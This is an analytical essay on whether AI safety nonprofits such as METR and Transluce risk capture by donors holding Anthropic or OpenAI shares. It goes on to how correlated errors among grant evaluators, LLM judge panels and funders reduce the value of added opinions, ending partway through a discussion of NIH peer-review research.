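Much more money may soon come from Anthropic's founders and employees. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. By October, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At that price, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion if each founder still owns about 1.8 percent.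 About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a program that matches their equity donations. One employee described a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, the most the program would match.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Some donors will prefer to fund vaccines or farm animal welfare, and some may not follow through. The founders would also keep a great deal of power after giving their money away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a company through which they direct 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters.

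Anthropic has promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that the fund doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back (*Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026).

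Of these funders, the OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to an AI company. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, worth roughly $180 billion, and according to the company it has final authority over OpenAI's safety decisions. TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, perhaps $250 million of it on AI safety. A grantee that criticized OpenAI's safety decisions would be criticizing its own funder. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts the foundation as an AI developer when it reports its funding sources, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

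### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Funders had ties to AI companies well before any of these shares were worth billions. In 2017 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, promised to donate $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The foundation's advisor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said it wanted a role in how OpenAI approached safety and governance, according to Newsio.

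Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is now married to Daniela Amodei, who was an early OpenAI employee, as was her brother Dario. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky had once been Dario's roommate, and that he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president.

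Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. A reader asked whether he was among the people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. He replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

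In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He led the February 2026 revision, which recommends that AI companies commission outside reviews of their safety claims from bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported that he also noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer could therefore meet the policy's requirement to own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from employees who do.

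### The argument for capture

The worry is that such a reviewer would be captured, meaning it would serve the interests of the company it is supposed to check. According to one critic, who made the argument at length in early 2026, effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and many of them went to work at AI companies. Some of the companies became enormously valuable, which made these employees rich. They now give their money away with the help of advisors from the same movement, and some of it goes to organizations that evaluate their employers.

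On this account, capture begins when a grantee becomes less able to report findings that would hurt its donors, even if it has no such findings yet. If a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs, the arrangement is unsound even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest, because the institute would struggle to report that a drug had failed. Similarly, even if everyone in AI safety is sincere and Anthropic is behaving well, Anthropic's evaluators would still be less able to call for limits on it.

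Donors can influence AI safety work without threatening any grantee. Those who believe in Anthropic will tend to support evaluations that fit into its safety policy, and will tend not to support PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Over time, groups that do such evaluations grow, while groups like PauseAI do not. The donors' own ideas of good safety work may also narrow, because their colleagues and friends mostly share them. A commenter said that Anthropic mainly hires people who already agree with its approach, so part of the narrowing happens before anyone starts work. Nobody can measure whether a grant has made a catastrophe less likely, so donors rely on experts, many of whom work at AI companies or for groups that the same donors fund.

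The critic thought the weakest step in the argument was from many individual donations to the capture of a whole field. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and some of them dislike its policies, just as employees of drug companies sometimes donate to the industry's opponents. But the argument can hold without all of them agreeing, as long as enough of them favor the same kinds of work to shift total funding.

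Funding from other sources could prevent this. Governments are paying for more safety research, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund the field. Strong conflict-of-interest rules might also help, though the critic did not know what rules Coefficient Giving had. Coefficient Giving asks staff to declare their own financial interests, which do not include Moskovitz's shares.

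The argument comes with predictions for about 2031. If it is right:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
2. Organizations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
3. The budget of METR, an independent evaluator, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

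The critic will concede if more than half the field's money comes from outside the industry and the field's findings have led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first prediction could easily come true. The funders listed earlier expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so new donors would need to add $1.2 billion a year to reach 40 percent of the total. That amount is less than 1 percent of what the founders' pledges may be worth. But reaching 40 percent would only show dependence on the new donors, which the argument already assumes. The prediction could come true even if the critic is wrong, since Anthropic money could supply 45 percent of the total while more than half came from outside the industry.

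The second prediction is a better test of capture, but it would need a fair comparison. PauseAI might grow slowly because donors want to protect Anthropic, or because they think street protests don't work. Comparing groups that use similar methods but want different policies would help separate these explanations.

### The accusations against METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside them with access similar to an employee's. A few days later the writer Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos reported on it but had not verified its claims.

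Bass (2026) alleges that METR depends on Good Ventures' Anthropic shares and so cannot risk harming Anthropic. He says the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In his account, the frightening articles make Anthropic's models seem powerful and build support for regulation that METR would help carry out. He says this makes Anthropic more valuable, which pays for more articles and evaluators.

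| Bass's allegation | What public records show |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation | Moskovitz confirms it |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | That is about the most they could have been worth at the May 2026 valuation |
| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unconfirmed; its latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic |
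| Good Ventures' money sustains METR | METR's list of main funders includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models |
| The same money supports Tarbell | Coefficient Giving has awarded it $3.7 million and supplied most of its funding as of 2025 |

The third allegation may be close to the truth. If the tax filing valued the shares at about $500 million and the foundation's other assets have not changed, the shares would now be about 45 percent of its total assets.

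Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to his organization. That is correct, because they belong to Good Ventures, a separate legal entity. But Good Ventures has no staff, as Stanford PACS notes, and it relies on Coefficient Giving to find most of its grants. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but it was described in the same interview as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, who may yet give some of their money through it.

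METR's published funding rules guard more strongly against this conflict of interest. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations that they direct. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had earlier described it as open to such donations if they made up less than half its funding. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute.

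Money tied to AI companies can still reach METR indirectly under these rules. METR's list of donors includes Longview's pooled funds and SFF, whose main donor has invested in Anthropic. The ban covers employees but does not mention investors or people who have left a company with their shares. The list ends with "many others", so a donor's absence from it is weak evidence that they gave nothing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard METR and other evaluators use lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

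Transluce fits the capture argument better than METR does. In 2025 it received 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and another 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It publishes these percentages and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The rule addresses the staff's own financial interests, but the organization still has a reason to keep its donors happy. Readers can at least take the published figures into account.

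### Would the shares change METR's findings?

Even if METR did receive money from Good Ventures, the value of the foundation's Anthropic shares would be a weak reason to judge Anthropic leniently. If a harsh report cut the company's value by 10 percent, which would be an extraordinary effect for one report, the foundation would lose 4.5 percent of its wealth, with 45 percent of its assets in Anthropic. If it then cut every grant equally, METR would lose 4.5 percent of its grant. METR would lose the whole grant if an angry donor stopped funding it. The danger therefore comes more from how donors react to bad news than from the pool of shares that Bass describes.

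The donor, Good Ventures, has more at stake. A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value could cost it $77 million, more than the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced over six months in 2026.

Financial auditing shows that this kind of pressure can be real. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research in which auditors' financial incentives biased their findings in favor of management. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. But Enron paid Andersen directly and could have stopped at any time, whereas METR takes no fees from Anthropic and has more varied donors.

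Anthropic does control the access that METR needs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw from the audit. This criticism is more convincing than Bass's because it relies on facts that METR discloses and would still apply if every donor sold their shares.

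METR has still published criticism of Anthropic. In a May 2026 review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who know about a veto may still soften a draft without being asked.

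Newer terms reduce that risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees could use Anthropic's internal systems and publish without its approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and how the models work. But Anthropic still decides whether to invite them back.

Bass's theory would be hard to refute with this evidence, because a mild report from METR would support his claim that METR protects Anthropic, and an alarming one would support his claim that the network spreads fear to make the models look powerful. The capture argument is easier to test. If it is right, findings that imply Anthropic should stop or accept outside control should be missing.

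### Do these donors fund Anthropic's critics?

In one clear case, Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, has funded work that conflicts with the company's interests. MIRI wants to halt the race to build superintelligent AI, which would end Anthropic's main business. People who believe in capture expect MIRI to be among the groups that get no Anthropic money. Yet most of SFF's 2025 recommendation for MIRI was Tallinn's matching pledge. Recommenders chose the grant, so it is stronger evidence about his method than about his own opinions. But he could have reduced it, and evidently he reduced it little or not at all.

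Anthropic's employees have supported some of the politicians who want to regulate the company. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that they had given $186,000 to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's law on advanced AI, and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who has written similar bills in California. These donations are evidence that employees support some binding safety rules. They are weaker evidence on whether employees would support a pause, since Anthropic could comply with a moderate law and keep growing.

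Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Transformer nonetheless published a long article on the risk that Anthropic's money would encourage groupthink, and disclosed its own funding in the article. The article quoted Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

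Elmore's accusation is hard to assess, because Coefficient Giving could have turned her down for many other reasons, and she has an obvious interest in the matter. The opposite complaint is common on the political right. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation, AFP reported. Both complaints could be partly right if the donors favor rules that Anthropic can accept and avoid funding groups that want to shut it down. The grants to MIRI suggest that not all the donors follow this pattern.

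### Losing money together and being wrong together

Donors with shares in the same company share a financial risk, which people sometimes confuse with shared judgment. Two foundations might each keep half their assets in Anthropic, even though one funds only theoretical research, the other funds only experiments, and their advisors agree about nothing. If Anthropic loses half its value, both foundations lose a quarter of their wealth and may have to cut grants at the same time. If one foundation instead owned farmland and the other owned government bonds, but they shared an advisor, their financial risks would be separate but they could make the same mistakes in choosing grants.

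Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic before they began discussing $1.5 trillion. On the same estimate of the founders' holdings, that change alone would cut the value of their pledges by about $50 billion, roughly 90 times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. If Anthropic's shares fell, OpenAI's would probably fall too, so the OpenAI Foundation would be a poor backup.

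TNW argues that a crash would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the need for checks grew. Whether the need would grow depends on what caused the crash. If an AI system did serious damage and investors pulled out, the field would need more money just as its budget shrank. If share prices fell because customers had lost interest in AI, the danger might shrink along with the budget.

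A crash would still be less damaging in one respect than the collapse of FTX in 2022. Some grantees had to return money from FTX's charity because the exchange had stolen from its customers. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares this way, even if the whole industry failed.

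Donors can protect their grantees by selling some shares early, keeping reserves in safer assets, or paying for several years at once. Selling would also remove the conflict of interest, but few holders seem eager to sell. When Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. A donor who sold every share but kept the same advisors would still fund the same projects, including the ones those advisors had misjudged.

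## How similar judgment becomes correlated error

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who would not have made the first person's mistake. A standard way to calculate how many independent opinions a panel is worth requires knowing how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety advisors, so any calculation for a grant panel has to assume a value for that correlation.

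### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose every project deserves a score out of 10. An evaluator's error is the score she gives minus the score the project deserves. If her scores are right on average but typically off by 2 points, her error variance (the average squared error) is 2², or 4. The correlation r between two evaluators' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

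A panel of n evaluators averages its scores. Squaring the sum of their errors produces n terms for the individual evaluators and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of them. If each evaluator has variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, every individual term averages σ² and every pair term averages rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m fully independent evaluators, the pair terms vanish and the variance is σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

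m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With six evaluators and r = 0.6, this is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5. Adding six more of the same kind raises it only to 12 / 7.6 = 1.58. It never exceeds 1/r, which is 1.67 here, however many join.

The ceiling exists because each error has a shared part and a private part. In this example, the shared part accounts for 60 percent of the variance. It might come from an argument all six have read or a rumor they have all heard. Averaging the panel's scores tends to cancel the private parts, but it does not reduce the shared part, which is the same in every score.

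*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyzes these limits for information sources in general and describes the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth an equal or smaller number of independent ones.

### Replacing evaluators instead of adding them

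Now suppose the funder replaces three of the original six with equally accurate people from another field. The newcomers share errors with one another at the same rate as the original members did, but their errors are unrelated to those of the remaining three. The panel's effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.73.

| Panel | Effective number | Typical error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
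| One evaluator | 1 | 2.00 |
| Six similar evaluators | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Twelve similar evaluators | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Any number of similar evaluators, at best | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Three from each of two unrelated groups | 2.73 | 1.21 |
| Six fully independent evaluators | 6 | 0.82 |

The newcomers could be much less accurate than the original members and still be worth including. With equal weights, the mixed panel would do worse than the original six only if the newcomers' error variance were more than about 2.6 times that of the original members. If an original member was typically off by 2 points, a newcomer could typically be off by 3.2. If the panel knew how accurate everyone was and gave the newcomers less weight accordingly, the newcomers' variance could be up to 10 times that of the original members.

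These assumptions are generous, because people who judge the same applications usually have something in common. If the correlation between the two groups were 0.3 instead of zero, the mixed panel would be worth 1.94 evaluators. That is still better than doubling the original panel, which costs more.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the ideal new member of a group is someone whose errors run opposite to the group's. The paper compares this to buying an asset that does well when an investor's other assets do badly. Its framework can also identify when a less skilled person with different opinions is a better addition than a more skilled one. But the calculation needs data on each person's past errors, so a funder could not do it from résumés.

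### A bias that everyone shares

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many projects. If all six evaluators score every project 1 point too high, their average is also 1 point too high, and it would be with six thousand people like them. The panel's average squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the variance left after averaging.

A bias that adds a point to every project's score may do little harm if the funder has a fixed budget and works down a ranked list, since the order stays the same. It matters more at a fund that approves every project above a fixed score, which would make too many grants. A bias toward one kind of project is harmful under both systems. For example, if former researchers all give research an extra point and advocacy none, a research project that deserves a 6 will tie with an advocacy campaign that deserves a 7. Across a mixed pool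 of applications, this bias appears as correlated error, because the evaluators all overrate the same projects.

### Panels of AI judges

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when they know the right answers. Some of the clearest recent measurements come from AI development, where panels of language models often grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five alone were equivalent to almost as many.

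All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The panel also beat its best model by only 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions, and it lost to that model by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. This is consistent with Davis-Stober and colleagues' finding that combining judgments is almost always better than picking one person, because they make an exception for cases where the best member can be identified with certainty. Kohli could identify the best model only because the answers were known.

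Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether adding weaker but different judges helps, using models that chose the better of two responses. Six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, and models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. Adding five smaller, less accurate models raised the equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

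Whether that improved the verdicts depended on the task. On the first set of comparisons, the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the six leading models and 93.3 percent for a panel of just three leading models. On a second set, about safety, even those three models were right only 71 percent of the time individually. The mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time on that set, compared with 68 percent for the panel of three. So a funder with excellent evaluators could lose accuracy by adding weaker ones for variety, but the risk is smaller if the best evaluators are not much better than the rest.

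Grant advisors may share more or fewer errors than language models do, so the numbers do not apply to them. The finding about companies is still a useful warning that evaluators from separate organizations can have very similar blind spots.

### Majority votes and shared sources

The classic result on yes-or-no decisions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, that all voters are equally reliable, and that their errors are independent. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

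If five voters are each right 70 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. If they all copy one person's opinion half the time, their majority is right 70 percent of the time when they copy, so its overall accuracy falls to 77 percent. Even a million voters who copied this often would reach only 85 percent, about one point more than five independent voters.

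Voters can make the same errors without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't make them statistically independent, because people may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts.

In such cases a larger panel can make worse decisions. Suppose the available evidence is helpful for 80 percent of projects and misleading for the other 20 percent. Each evaluator is right 80 percent of the time when the evidence is helpful and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading, or 70 percent of the time overall.

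| Who decides | Right when the evidence helps | Right when it misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| Majority of a very large panel | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

The larger panel is better overall but almost always wrong about the misleading projects. It will also look confident, because about 70 percent of its members will agree on the wrong answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a group can at best become "as good as the facts" its members rely on. To do better on these projects, a funder needs new evidence or someone who interprets the existing evidence differently.

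### What the theorems about diversity prove

Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states an exact relationship between a group's accuracy and the differences among its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions

His example uses seven experts' forecasts of the 2005 National Football League draft. Their average squared error, added up over a dozen players, was 137.3, and the variance of their predictions was 102.9. Subtracting the variance from the average error gives 34.4, the squared error of their averaged forecast. The best individual expert had a squared error of 75, so the averaged forecast beat all seven.

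Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy. The equation is always true but easy to misuse, because changing one evaluator usually changes both terms on the right. Suppose a project deserves a 6, one evaluator gives it a 4, and the funder can choose among three people for the second opinion.

| Second evaluator's score | Average squared error | Variance of the two scores | Squared error of the average |
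|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 |

Both of the more unusual evaluators are less accurate than the one who says 5. The one who says 9 improves the average because her mistake offsets her colleague's. The one who says 1 also adds diversity but makes the average much worse. The funder can't tell which of them it has hired until the project's real value is known. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the same general point and criticizes Page for saying in a lecture that a large collective error requires low diversity. Romaniega also notes that Page is more careful elsewhere, where Page writes that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

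A second, more famous result comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which Lu Hong and Page imagined people searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person has a few methods for improving a solution and gets stuck when none of them works, but a colleague with other methods may be able to continue. The best individuals tend to have similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. In a computer simulation, ten randomly chosen solvers outperformed the ten best. Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page summarizes as "diversity trumps ability". It requires a hard problem, solvers who all have some relevant skill, for every imperfect solution someone who can improve it, and reasonably large teams drawn from a large pool.

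*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that supporters have cited this mathematical result in favor of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated, because it lacks the assumption that no two solutions are equally good, and trivial once that assumption is added. To show why it is trivial, she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die, with unlimited copies of each. A team picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. If 10,000 rolls are made instead, the best fifty solvers picked will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, and in the model identical copies achieve no more together than one does alone. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one member of it,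 having already assumed that the whole pool always succeeds and that no single member does.

Thompson also repeated the simulation, which the theorem does not cover. Random teams did beat the best individuals, but teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

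Others have defended Hong and Page. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but her discussion of randomness valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) argues that diversity does explain the result and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

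Even if the defenders are right, the theorem applies poorly to choosing grants. It assumes that everyone can recognize a better solution when they see one and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. Romaniega constructs a similar model in which one kind of mistake by one member of the diverse group is enough for the able group to win. Grant evaluators disagree about which projects are better, and can easily talk a colleague out of a correct opinion. The theorem might be more relevant to improving a proposal, where an applicant can try each suggestion and keep the ones that work.

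### How the decision rule changes the cost

The effect of shared errors depends on how a funder combines its advisers' opinions. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, while SFF's method lets one keen recommender fund a project that the others would reject.

Suppose five evaluators consider two good projects. Each evaluator has a 70 percent chance of recognizing the merits of the conventional project, but only a 20 percent chance of recognizing those of the unusual one. The table gives each project's chance of funding when a majority must approve and when one enthusiast is enough. Requiring a majority treats a lone enthusiast much as averaging does.

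| Project and rule | Independent opinions | All copy one opinion half the time | All always copy one opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, majority | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Conventional, one enthusiast | almost 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Unusual, majority | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| Unusual, one enthusiast | 67% | 44% | 20% |

A majority rule buries the unusual project when opinions are independent, because the one person who likes it is usually outvoted. Copying actually improves its chances, since an enthusiast's opinion is sometimes the one that everybody copies. Under the other rule, the unusual project does well as long as the evaluators differ, and loses most of that advantage when they don't. A fund that relies on enthusiasts therefore has more to lose from hiring similar people, at least if it hopes to find good projects that others miss. (Similar opinions also reduce the number of harmful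 projects that find a backer, as the unilateralist's curse implies.)

A more sophisticated rule could discount agreement among people who tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tried this with their AI judges and found that the best rule depended on whether most of the panel or only a small group shared the errors. They recommend choosing a rule using some trusted examples with known answers. On eight sets of factual questions, this method selected a plain majority vote every time.

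The same problem can arise between funders. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers who all screen applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that this can lower the overall quality of hiring even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's alternative. For example, two funders' staff might each recognize 70 percent of good projects, while a shared screener would recognize 80 percent. Each funder would do better by using the screener. But if the two staffs made errors independently, together they would recognize 91 percent of good projects, while with the screener both funders would miss the same 20 percent. This comparison leaves out bad projects, which would also have two chances of approval if the funders judged separately.

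*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes how, if every company uses the same system and wants the same things, some people will get interviews everywhere and others nowhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of being rejected everywhere. Their doubt is relevant to proposals for more separate funders, because funders who use different methods but share preferences can also all reject the same applicants.

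### When one refusal leads to another

Funders can also come to share an error by learning of one another's decisions. One commenter on an unsuccessful search for funding argued that another funder's refusal may be a good reason for caution, but that the community could miss excellent projects if everyone gives too much weight to a few grantmakers' opinions.

A simple model shows how early refusals can lead to more refusals. A project that is equally likely to be good or bad goes to ten funders in turn. Each funder forms an impression that is right 70 percent of the time, knows who has already refused, and follows its own impression if the evidence is evenly balanced.

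1. The first funder has an unfavorable impression and refuses.
2. The second also has an unfavorable impression and refuses. A favorable one would have balanced the first refusal, and the second funder would have paid for the project.
3. The third has a favorable impression. But it correctly infers two unfavorable ones from the earlier refusals, and calculates that the project has only a 30 percent chance of being good. It refuses.
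4. The fourth learns nothing from the third refusal, because the third funder would have refused whatever it thought. The fourth is in the same position and refuses too, as do all the rest.

Economists call this an information cascade. All ten funders refuse a good project whenever the first two wrongly refuse it, which happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the funders judged separately, the chance of all ten refusing it would be less than 1 in 100,000. The cascade also has the benefit of stopping 49 percent of bad projects, whereas ten funders judging separately would all refuse only 3 percent.

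Similar advisors make cascades both more common and more misleading. If the second funder adopts the first one's opinion half the time, perhaps because they consult the same expert, the chance that both refuse a good project rises from 9 percent to 19.5 percent. Two refusals are then weaker evidence that a project is bad. A third funder with a favorable impression should give the project a 43 percent chance of being good, but will estimate 30 percent if it mistakes the refusals for independent opinions. If a grant is worth making at a 40 percent chance, the third funder will refuse a project it should have funded.

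Real refusals are often even weaker evidence about a project's quality. Good Ventures avoids some areas regardless of how good a project is, and a fund that has run out of money has to refuse good applicants. An applicant who can show they were refused for such a reason gives the next funder grounds to ignore the refusal, but short rejection letters make this difficult to show.

### Measuring errors without an answer key

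Kohli could count the items that all nine models got wrong because 100 people had already labeled each item. Alignment grants have no comparable answer key, because nobody can measure how much a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The jury theorem requires only that a decision be right or wrong, but measuring the correlation of errors requires knowing which it was.

Correlated decisions are easier to observe than correlated errors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares how often one applicant is rejected for every position with how often that would happen if the rejections were unrelated. If three funders each refuse 70 percent of the same 100 applicants, all three would refuse about 34 of them by chance (0.7³). If the real number is 50, the funders' decisions are correlated. But those 50 applicants may have had weak proposals, and perfect evaluators would agree on every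 case without making any errors.

Detailed scores don't remove the ambiguity. If the scores of any two members of a six-person panel have a correlation of 0.8, and each member's scores have a variance of 8, at least two explanations fit those scores equally well.

| | Evaluators share errors | Evaluators are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the projects' real quality | 4 | 6.4 |
| Variance of each evaluator's errors | 4 | 1.6 |
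| Correlation between errors | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correlation between scores | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effective number of evaluators | 1.5 | 6 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 2.67 | 0.27 |

In the first case, the panel's average has ten times the error variance, but the two sets of scores would look the same. So an outsider who sees strong agreement can't tell whether the evaluators share a blind spot or are all good at their jobs.

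Weak agreement is more informative, because it can limit how correlated evaluators' errors are. If their errors are unrelated to how good the projects really are, the correlation between their errors can't be higher than the correlation between their scores. A six-person panel whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 would then be worth at least 2.4 independent evaluators. The limit may not hold if everyone underrates the very best projects, because their errors then depend on quality. This exception would be serious for funders who expect most of their impact to come from a few enormous successes.

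## What research on scientific peer review shows

Science funders have better evidence than alignment funders about whether they chose well. Citations are a rough guide to the value of published research, and public agencies keep records of their decisions for decades. Researchers have used these records, along with a few experiments, to test whether reviewers favor people close to them and ideas similar to their own, and whether that closeness also makes them better judges.

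Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Up to three members of a committee score each application first. The committee drops the weakest third to half and discusses the rest, and then every member votes. The NIH funds applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out.

### Reviewers who know the work

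In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant, of which 24,404 succeeded. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure the quality of each project, she matched the application to the applicant's papers on the same topic and counted how often those papers were later cited. She could do this for rejected projects too, because scientists often apply to the NIH with the research nearly finished and publish it even if they are refused.

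Good scientists get more citations from reviewers, so a simple comparison would have made merit look like favoritism. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and assess eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, but permanent members have more influence.

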